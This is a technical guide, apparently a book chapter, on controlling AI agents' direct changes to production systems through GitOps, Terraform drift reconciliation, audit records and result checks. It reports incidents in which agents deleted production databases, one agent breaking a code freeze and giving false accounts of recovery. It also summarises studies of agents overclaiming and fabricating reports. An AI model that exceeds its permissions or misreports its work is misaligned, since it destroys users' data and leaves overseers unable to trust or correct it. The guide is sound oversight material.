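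*Field ownership* is a broader way to share control of an object. Kubernetes records which program last set each field, and Argo CD can ignore all fields that belong to a named program. An example in Argo CD's documentation ignores every field set by `kube-controller-manager`, the program that runs Kubernetes' built-in controllers. A team shouldn't have Argo CD ignore its agent's fields this way, because Argo CD would stop reporting the agent's changes to program versions and memory limits as well as to replica counts. Each caller also supplies its own name, so another tool could use the agent's name and have its changes ignored too.

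Kubernetes can also enforce ownership through server-side apply, which rejects a file that would change a field belonging to another program unless the caller forces the change. GitOps controllers commonly force it, so ownership alone may not protect the agent's value. Leaving the `replicas` line out of the file in Git is cleaner, because the controller then has no value to enforce. The team should try this on a test service first, because removing the line from an existing file can make Kubernetes reset the number of replicas to its default of 1.

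An autoscaler is the best choice if the number of replicas depends on traffic. The file in Git then sets a range, such as 3 to 12 replicas, and the autoscaler picks a number within it. Reviewers approve the limits, though they can't see how many replicas are running at any moment. If 3 seems too low, an agent can propose a higher minimum in a pull request. If the agent scales the service directly, the autoscaler will soon overwrite the change, unless the agent scaled the service to 0. Kubernetes' autoscaler normally stops working in that case, so the service stays down. Argo CD won't report this if the team has configured it to ignore the replica count.

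*A timed pause* suits an incident in which engineers need to try several changes. Argo CD offers three ways to do it, and they differ in what people can still see:

- Turning off automated sync keeps the comparison running, so Argo CD still shows the application as "OutOfSync". In an application with several sources of files, turning off only self-healing isn't enough, because a change in one source can trigger a sync that reverts the others.
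- A sync window blocks syncs on a schedule. In an example from Argo CD, the entry `deny:0 2 * * *:1h` blocks them for an hour from 2 AM every day. The window ends by itself, but it also comes back the next day unless someone removes it.
- An annotation makes Argo CD skip the application completely. Argo CD's *Skip Application Reconcile* warns that the application's status then stops updating, so a screen may keep showing "Synced" from before the pause. The feature is experimental, and the documentation generally advises against using it to pause applications during disaster recovery.

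Turning off automated sync is the safest choice for most incidents. However, a pause affects the whole application, so a security fix merged in the meantime won't reach production. Each pause needs a named owner and an end time, and a scheduled job should turn automated sync back on if the owner forgets. Before sync resumes, the owner has to commit any change worth keeping to Git, or the controller will undo it.

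### Terraform waits for the next plan

Terraform normally does nothing about a direct change until someone runs it again. An agent's fix can therefore work for weeks and then fail during a colleague's unrelated deployment.

Terraform's plan compares the files with the resources it already manages. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Terraform treats the files as correct even when they are out of date, so the plan proposes reverting outside changes. Reverting a tag does little harm, but other reversions can be more serious. Suppose the shop runs a worker on one of Azure's cheap "spot" machines, which Azure can reclaim at short notice, and an agent replaces it with a standard machine during an outage. The file still specifies "spot", so the next plan will propose destroying the standard machine and creating a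 new spot one. A reviewer might miss this among forty other lines.

A plan may also omit some of the agent's changes. If the agent creates a machine outside Terraform, the plan won't mention it, because Terraform only checks resources that it manages. The machine keeps costing money, and reviewers can't tell from the files that it exists.

Engineers can run `terraform apply -refresh-only` to record changes made outside Terraform in its state file without reverting them. The command doesn't update the configuration files, so the next ordinary plan will still propose reverting the changes.

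Terraform's state file links the configuration to real cloud resources. If someone loses the file or replaces it with an old copy, Terraform can act on the wrong objects even when the configuration is correct.

### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

A wrong state file led to the loss of Alexey Grigorev's course platform, DataTalks.Club, on 26 February 2026. In his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (published as alexeyondata), he explains that the setup mistake on his new laptop was only the first thing to go wrong.

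Grigorev was moving another website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He added it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, which saved perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two apart, but he told it to go ahead.

At about 10 PM, Grigorev let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. He noticed a long list of new resources, although the infrastructure already existed. Terraform had no record of that infrastructure because the state file was still on his old computer, so it started building a second copy. He cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

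He asked the agent to find and delete the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool. While it worked, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the old state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one.

The agent then announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that this would be cleaner than deleting the resources one by one. Grigorev found this logical, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and didn't stop it. By then the command meant something else:

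| State file in use | Resources it listed | Effect of a Terraform command |
|---|---|---|
| None, on the new laptop | Nothing | `apply` began creating a second copy of everything |
| The new one from that run | The duplicates | `destroy` would have removed only the duplicates |
| The old one from the archive | The live course platform | `destroy` removed production |

The agent destroyed the database, the private network, the container cluster, the load balancers and the server used for remote access. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Its automated snapshots disappeared too.

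Around midnight Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10 percent to his bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. He rebuilt the rest of the infrastructure with Terraform while he waited. He writes that he would have permanently lost the data for older courses without that snapshot.

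Grigorev teaches Terraform, as he says in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, so inexperience doesn't explain the deletion well. Two ordinary checks would probably have prevented it. By default, `terraform destroy` lists everything it will delete and waits for confirmation, and that list would have included the database. Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation. The other check was possible an hour earlier. When a plan proposes creating infrastructure that already exists, the team should stop, find the right state file and run the plan again. Anyone who deletes objects before then is guessing which ones are duplicates.

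Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop. He turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, and he keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night a job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it. Agents no longer run Terraform commands for him. He reviews each plan and runs each destructive command himself. This is sensible, but he might still have approved the wrong `destroy` at 11 PM. He is considering a separate AWS account for the new website, which would protect production even from that mistake, provided the agent only had a login for the new account.

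### Bringing a direct change back into the repository

Suppose during an outage the shop's team makes two direct changes in AWS. An engineer enlarges a cache server, and an agent creates an extra read-only copy of the database, called `shop-read-2`. Terraform manages the cache server but has no record of the copy. The team can bring both changes into Git in five steps. Until it finishes, nobody should apply other Terraform changes, because any apply could shrink the cache server back to its old size.

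Running `terraform plan` detects the change to the cache server, because its size no longer matches the file. It doesn't show the database copy, so someone has to search the cloud's audit log for resources created through the gateway or an emergency login. Scheduling the plan to run every night catches changes that nobody reported.

**2. Deciding whether to keep or revert each change.** The service owner should decide, since a tool can't tell from the diff whether anyone still needs the change. Yang and colleagues interviewed people at a large cloud provider and found that engineers bypass Terraform to fix incidents, try out performance settings and turn on extra logging while debugging. A performance setting that worked should probably stay. The team should revert temporary logging, as well as any firewall rule opened in a hurry unless there is a good reason to keep it. Before any revert,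 someone should check that the Terraform plan won't replace the resource.

**3. Import new resources.** An import links an existing object to a block in the configuration. The agent can write this in the pull request:

```hcl
import {
  to = aws_db_instance.read_2
  id = "shop-read-2"
}
```

**4. Write the commit.** The agent changes the size in the cache server's file and adds a block describing the database copy. For a single value such as the size, the agent can name the field and let ordinary code make the edit, as in Davineni's method. The pull request should include the reason for the original change, because the reviewer may not have been there during the outage.

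**5. Confirm an empty plan.** Before the merge, the plan should end like this:

```text
Plan: 1 to import, 0 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

If the plan shows "1 to add", the import is missing and Terraform would create another database copy. If it shows "1 to change", a value in the file still differs from the live system. If the plan would destroy anything, the team should stop and find out why. After the merge and the apply, a second plan should show no changes.

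Kubernetes files need no import because Argo CD keeps no separate state file. If someone created an object directly, the agent writes a file with the same kind, name and namespace, and Argo CD takes over the object at the next sync. For the web service, the agent changes the replica count in Git from 3 to 10. If self-healing is on, this commit is the only way to make the fix last.

### NSync and the general agent

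Yang and colleagues built NSync, a system that automates most of this work. It starts from the cloud's audit log, because every console click, command and script ends in a call to the cloud's API. The log therefore includes new resources that a Terraform plan would miss. Some commercial tools look for such resources by scanning the whole account, but this requires constant API calls.

NSync first removes read-only calls and failed retries. A language model labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. Fixed rules then reduce the calls to their lasting effect. If an engineer attached a disk, detached it and attached it again, NSync keeps one attachment.

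An agent then edits the Terraform files. It can't test its edits by applying them, since that would change production, so it gets two tools. One lists only the resources that still differ and where they appear in the files. The other makes the agent review and justify each edit. After a successful run, the agent can save what it learned about the project, such as the right format for an import.

Yang and colleagues tested NSync on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects, each with 47 to 1,930 resources. They based most cases on AWS's instructions for common maintenance tasks. They compared NSync with a general agent that had file-editing tools and a shell, and both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the same logs. They counted an attempt as correct if the final plan contained only the necessary imports.

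| System | Correct on a single attempt | At least one of three attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| General agent | 49% | 71% |
| NSync without saved lessons | 76% | 95% |
| NSync | 80% | 97% |

The 80 percent figure is closer than the headline 97 percent to what a reviewer would experience, because one pull request in five would be wrong. Yang and colleagues could identify the correct attempt by comparing each one with a known answer, which a team doesn't have. The team's own plan would reveal a wrong value, but not a new resource that the agent left out.

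The long output of `terraform plan` filled the general agent's context, and the agent sometimes concluded that applying the old files would solve the problem. If it had been able to act on that conclusion, it would have undone the fix. NSync's short list of differences seems to account for much of its advantage. On one project, removing the tool that produces this list cut NSync's three-attempt result from 98 to 60 percent, close to the general agent's 57 percent. A team could probably get some of the benefit by giving its own agent a shortened plan that lists only the drift.

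NSync treats every direct change as one the team wants to keep. Yang and colleagues leave the choice between keeping and reverting to future work, so a person still has to make it before NSync runs. Otherwise NSync could write an agent's mistake into the repository, where it would look like an approved change. The tests also created drift by applying altered Terraform files, which guaranteed that Terraform could express every change. That may not be true of real emergency changes. Newer models would probably do better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with one.

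### Faulty tools and too many alerts

Later work deals with detecting drift. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can't easily distinguish a broken system from a broken tool. If a log command returns nothing, the service may have stopped or the command may have failed. In RIVA, one agent reaches a conclusion only after another has checked the same point with two different tools, for example by pinging a machine and sending it a message.

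In tests where one tool silently returned nothing, RIVA completed 50.0 percent of tasks and an ordinary agent completed 27.3 percent. With working tools, RIVA completed 43.8 percent and the ordinary agent 28.0 percent. RIVA unexpectedly did better with a broken tool, which suggests that the averages are noisy or cover different mixes of tasks. The tasks also came from a general benchmark for diagnosing faults, so the results are only indirect evidence about drift. Even so, a second check with a different tool takes little effort, and an agent should do one before it reports drift or tries to correct it.

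Real drift can also get lost among harmless differences. Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *Demo*, presents tfdrift, a program that sorts Terraform drift into four levels of severity, with access-rule changes at the top and label changes at the bottom. In a test with 62 deliberate changes, 34 came from autoscaling. Showing only the top two levels reduced the alerts from 62 to 17. It kept seven of the eight security changes, or 87.5 percent, although the paper gives 94 percent. The missing one was a change to a function's runtime version, which tfdrift had ranked as medium.

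The test included only eight security changes, too few to estimate how many a team would miss in practice. Sorting the alerts is still safer than hiding the lower-ranked ones, and someone can read the rest once a week. Bhagvanthakur found that 80 percent of the Terraform projects in the test environment couldn't be scanned at first because their settings files were missing. After a fix, 15 percent still failed. A drift report should therefore list the projects it couldn't check, so that readers don't mistake a failed scan for a finding of no drift.

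### What drift detection cannot see

Drift detection finds only differences in what the files describe. If an agent deletes 12,400 customer accounts, the database server still has the size, version and name given in the files, so Argo CD reports "Synced" and Terraform's plan is empty. The same is true after someone purges a cache, empties a queue or restarts a pod.

Argo CD also doesn't report an object that an agent creates directly in the cluster without declaring it in Git, unless the team turns on a separate warning for orphaned resources. When someone removes an object's file from Git, Argo CD marks the application as "OutOfSync" but leaves the object in the cluster by default.

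Drift detection can miss changes even to a declared resource. If an agent directly adds an environment variable that the web service's file doesn't mention, Argo CD may not count it as drift. Terraform likewise often ignores settings that its files leave out. A team can prevent some of these misses by writing important settings into the file even when they match the default. Deleted rows and purged caches can't be declared beforehand, so the team has to rely on a record of the commands.

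## Recording the action and checking its result

With no extra work, a commit and its pull request record the exact change, the author, the reviewer, the time and usually the reason. The commit also stores the ID of its parent commit, which identifies the files as they were before. Git computes each ID from the commit's contents and its parent's ID, so nobody can rewrite an old commit without changing the ID of every later one. The author's name is the least reliable part of the record because Git copies it from a setting that anyone can edit, so the account that opened the pull request is better evidence of who made the change.

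A command leaves none of this unless the team collects it.

### A record for one command

Take the shop's deletion of abandoned accounts. Wednesday's run stopped because the count was too high, and it used up its approval. Thursday's run therefore has its own approval and its own record:

| Field | Thursday's deletion | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Anna, data team | Her login to the gateway |
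| Agent and model | `agent-shop-ops`, session 5521, Claude Opus 5 | Gateway log and the agent's configuration |
| Approved text | `purge_accounts.sql`, fingerprint `9f2c41`, 11,780 to 13,020 rows, approved by Tom and Ines | Gateway's approvals table |
| Executed text | Fingerprint `9f2c41` | Gateway log, checked against the database audit log |
| Target | Database `shop` on server `db-prod-1` | Gateway's connection, checked against the database log |
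| State before | 12,460 matching accounts | The script's own count |
| State after | 12,457 accounts deleted, 3 still present | A separate query after the run |
| Outcome | Succeeded, 14:02 to 14:04 | Exit code and times in the gateway log |
| Ticket | OPS-341 | The request |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the script's text, so any edit to the script changes the fingerprint. If the fingerprint of the script that ran matches that of the approved script, the two scripts are the same.

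The gateway should write the first half of the record before it runs anything. Vanlightly recommends this technique, called journaling, because engineers can then see what a program was about to do when it failed. He also recommends append-only logs, in which people correct a wrong entry by adding a new entry.

Database audit logs show what reached the database, including commands that bypassed the gateway. They need some setup, because PostgreSQL's ordinary statement log can show the script's second part as one block of code, while the pgAudit extension also logs each `DELETE` inside it. These logs may contain customers' details, so the team should restrict who can read them.

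Cloud audit trails cover calls to the cloud provider's API. AWS CloudTrail records who deleted a database server, but not who deleted rows inside it. By default, it also leaves out most operations on stored data, such as deleting a single file from a storage bucket. Kubernetes can log each request with the account, the action and the object, but a team that runs its own cluster has to turn this on. The agent must not be able to edit or delete any of these logs.

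### When the agent uses a person's login

If the agent runs the deletion with Anna's database login, the audit log will show that Anna deleted 12,457 accounts. The team can't tell from the log whether she typed the command, approved it in a prompt or had no part in it. They also can't search the log for everything else the agent did that week.

A rule requiring a second person's approval also has little value if the agent can request a command under its own name and approve it under Anna's. After an incident, the team can't suspend the agent without also locking Anna out.

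Google gives every agent an identity separate from any person's, partly so that agents can never perform actions reserved for people. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that each agent action must have a complete, immutable record under that identity. The record must also include the requester's name, because an entry that lists only `agent-shop-ops` doesn't identify who asked for the accounts to be deleted. If several agents share an account, a session number distinguishes them.

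Google's agents also log the signals they used, the explanations they considered and their reasons for choosing an action. This record helps engineers find out why an agent chose badly. It belongs in a separate field from the outcome, because an agent's account of what happened can be wrong.

### The Replit incident

Replit's platform lets people build software by describing it to an agent, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin used it to build an app for SaaStr, a community he founded for software businesses, and posted about his progress on X.

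By 18 July, Lemkin was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and reports and gave false test results, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had also declared a code freeze. A file of instructions for the agent prohibited further changes without explicit permission, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text, and the agent could still write to the production database because the app, unknown to Lemkin, used the same database for development and live data.

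On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the database. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reproduces some of the agent's messages. In one, the agent reported that the database "appears empty" and suggested that something had cleared it since Lemkin last logged in. In another, it admitted running `npm run db:push`, probably a shortcut for the schema command `drizzle-kit push`, without permission. It wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database and had thought the command was safe because Drizzle detected no changes.

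If the database was already empty, this command can't have emptied it. The first queries may have failed for some other reason, or an earlier command may have deleted the data. The Stack notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and Replit doesn't seem to have published a detailed post-mortem.

The agent then told Lemkin that Replit couldn't roll back databases and that it had destroyed every version. He tried a rollback anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked. As The Stack points out, Replit's quick-start guide already stated that rollbacks include database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The agent may therefore have made the false claim about recovery without intending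 to deceive.

Other evidence supports some of the agent's claims and contradicts others:

| What the agent wrote | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Something had cleared the database since the last login | Masad confirmed that Replit's agent had deleted the data |
| It ran `db:push` after finding the database empty | No published log shows which command deleted the data |
| It had broken the freeze | Lemkin's posts agree, and he reported another violation on 20 July |
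| It had wiped records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies | SaaStr gives the same figures |
| It had destroyed months of work | SaaStr describes nine days of building |
| Nobody could recover the data | The rollback worked |

Even so, 80 Level reports as fact that Lemkin had spent months on the database, possibly because the agent said so in its message.

Lemkin questioned the agent at length and asked it to rate the severity of its actions. It answered 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, says forcing a model to admit a mistake is "a really bad idea". Such a confession is also weak evidence, like the PocketOS agent's explanation. The time would be better spent checking the database's log and the backups. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that in hindsight he would have challenged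 the agent's account.

Masad called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically and, according to SaaStr, restricted the agent to development by default. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to internal documentation and started work on a planning-only mode. The separate databases address the main cause of the deletion. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode can truly enforce a freeze. Replit's *Data recovery* now describes a separate recovery method for each database, with point-in-time restore for production.

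### How often agents misreport their work

Like the early Replit agent, newer agents give unreliable accounts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on five file-review tasks, one of which was a review of a Terraform configuration. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened. The final report was misleading in 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs. Most misleading reports claimed a full review, and the rest didn't mention the unopened files.

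Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that opened every file. This is relevant when an agent claims to have checked all ten services after a change. The figures come from a file-reading task, so they don't measure how often an agent misreports a production command.

Reports on ordinary development work are more accurate but still often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2 percent of 435 reports from real sessions. In a separate set of 339 such claims that users had challenged, 69.3 percent overstated success. In one case, an agent reported that a fix would create a database's missing tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every SQL statement.

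An unclear reply from a tool can lead an agent to make up a result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases, depending on the prompt. Agents told about the failure reported it honestly. A gateway should therefore return a plain "failed" or "unknown" and never an empty reply.

A second model is a weak check if it reads only the first model's closing message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that model judges tend to treat confident wording as evidence of completion. Yang and colleagues had more success with a detector that compares each claim with the session's records. It scored 93 percent on a measure that combines missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points more than the same model scored when given a one-line request. A team could use such a detector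 to flag doubtful reports, but it would still miss a failure that left no trace in the session.

### Deciding that the operation is done

**An independent query.** The gateway or an engineer checks the live system with a read-only login. The agent may suggest the query, but the record should contain the raw result, not the agent's summary. For the deletion, this query lists accounts that are in the saved copy and still in the live table:

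```sql
SELECT a.id, a.last_login
FROM accounts a
JOIN archive.accounts_purge_17 p ON p.id = a.id;
```

The query that checks the result should run on the primary database, because a replica may be a few seconds behind. For a cache purge, the equivalent check is to fetch a stylesheet from outside the company's network and see which version arrives.

The reviewer compares the result with what people approved. The number of deleted accounts is within the range Tom and Ines approved, and the query returns only the three accounts the script skipped. The reviewer also checks for effects nobody approved. The table's total should have fallen by 12,457, apart from new sign-ups and accounts that customers closed themselves. A larger fall would mean something else was deleting accounts.

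The team should watch the system for a period after the command runs, because some faults appear only when another program or a customer needs what the command removed. For a restarted pod, ten minutes of normal error rates may be enough. The deletion needs longer, perhaps a month, to cover the monthly report and any complaints. The team should choose the period before running the command and keep the saved copy at least until the period ends.

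**A named person closes the record.** Here Anna could close it, since she asked for the deletion and knows why it was needed. She reads the query result, confirms that no complaints have arrived, sets a date for deleting the copy and signs off. An agent can remind her and collect the evidence, but shouldn't close the record. If she can't confirm the result, the record stays open.

All this might take Anna 15 minutes, which is too long for a routine pod restart. For those restarts, an automatic check of the error rate can close the record, and a person can look at a sample of these records each week.

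### Measures worth tracking

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of production changes made through the repository | Whether people and agents still rely on direct changes | More small commits raise it, and direct changes that nobody logged are missing from the total |
| Break-glass uses per month | Failures that no playbook covers | A low number may mean that engineers use a forgotten login instead |
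| Writes in the audit logs with no gateway record or commit | Open routes around the gateway | Zero may mean that logging is off |
| Records still open after their watch period | Results that nobody has confirmed | People may close records without checking them |
| Agent reports that the independent check contradicted | How far the team can trust a particular agent | It falls if people check less carefully |

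The first measure, the share of changes made by commit, is the most tempting to use as a target and probably the easiest to misread. Suppose the shop makes 190 changes by commit and 10 by direct command in May, a share of 95 percent. In June an agent splits its work into smaller pull requests, and the shop makes 390 changes by commit and 10 by direct command. The share rises to 97.5 percent, although the number of direct commands hasn't changed. The share also counts the deletion of 12,400 accounts the same as a change to a banner's text. A team under pressure to raise the share may start restarting pods by committing timestamps, which weakens review.

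The number of direct commands, split by risk tier and by whether an agent or a person requested them, is harder to distort. It can still rise for a good reason, such as when the team closes an old route and sends its commands through the gateway, where it can count them for the first time.
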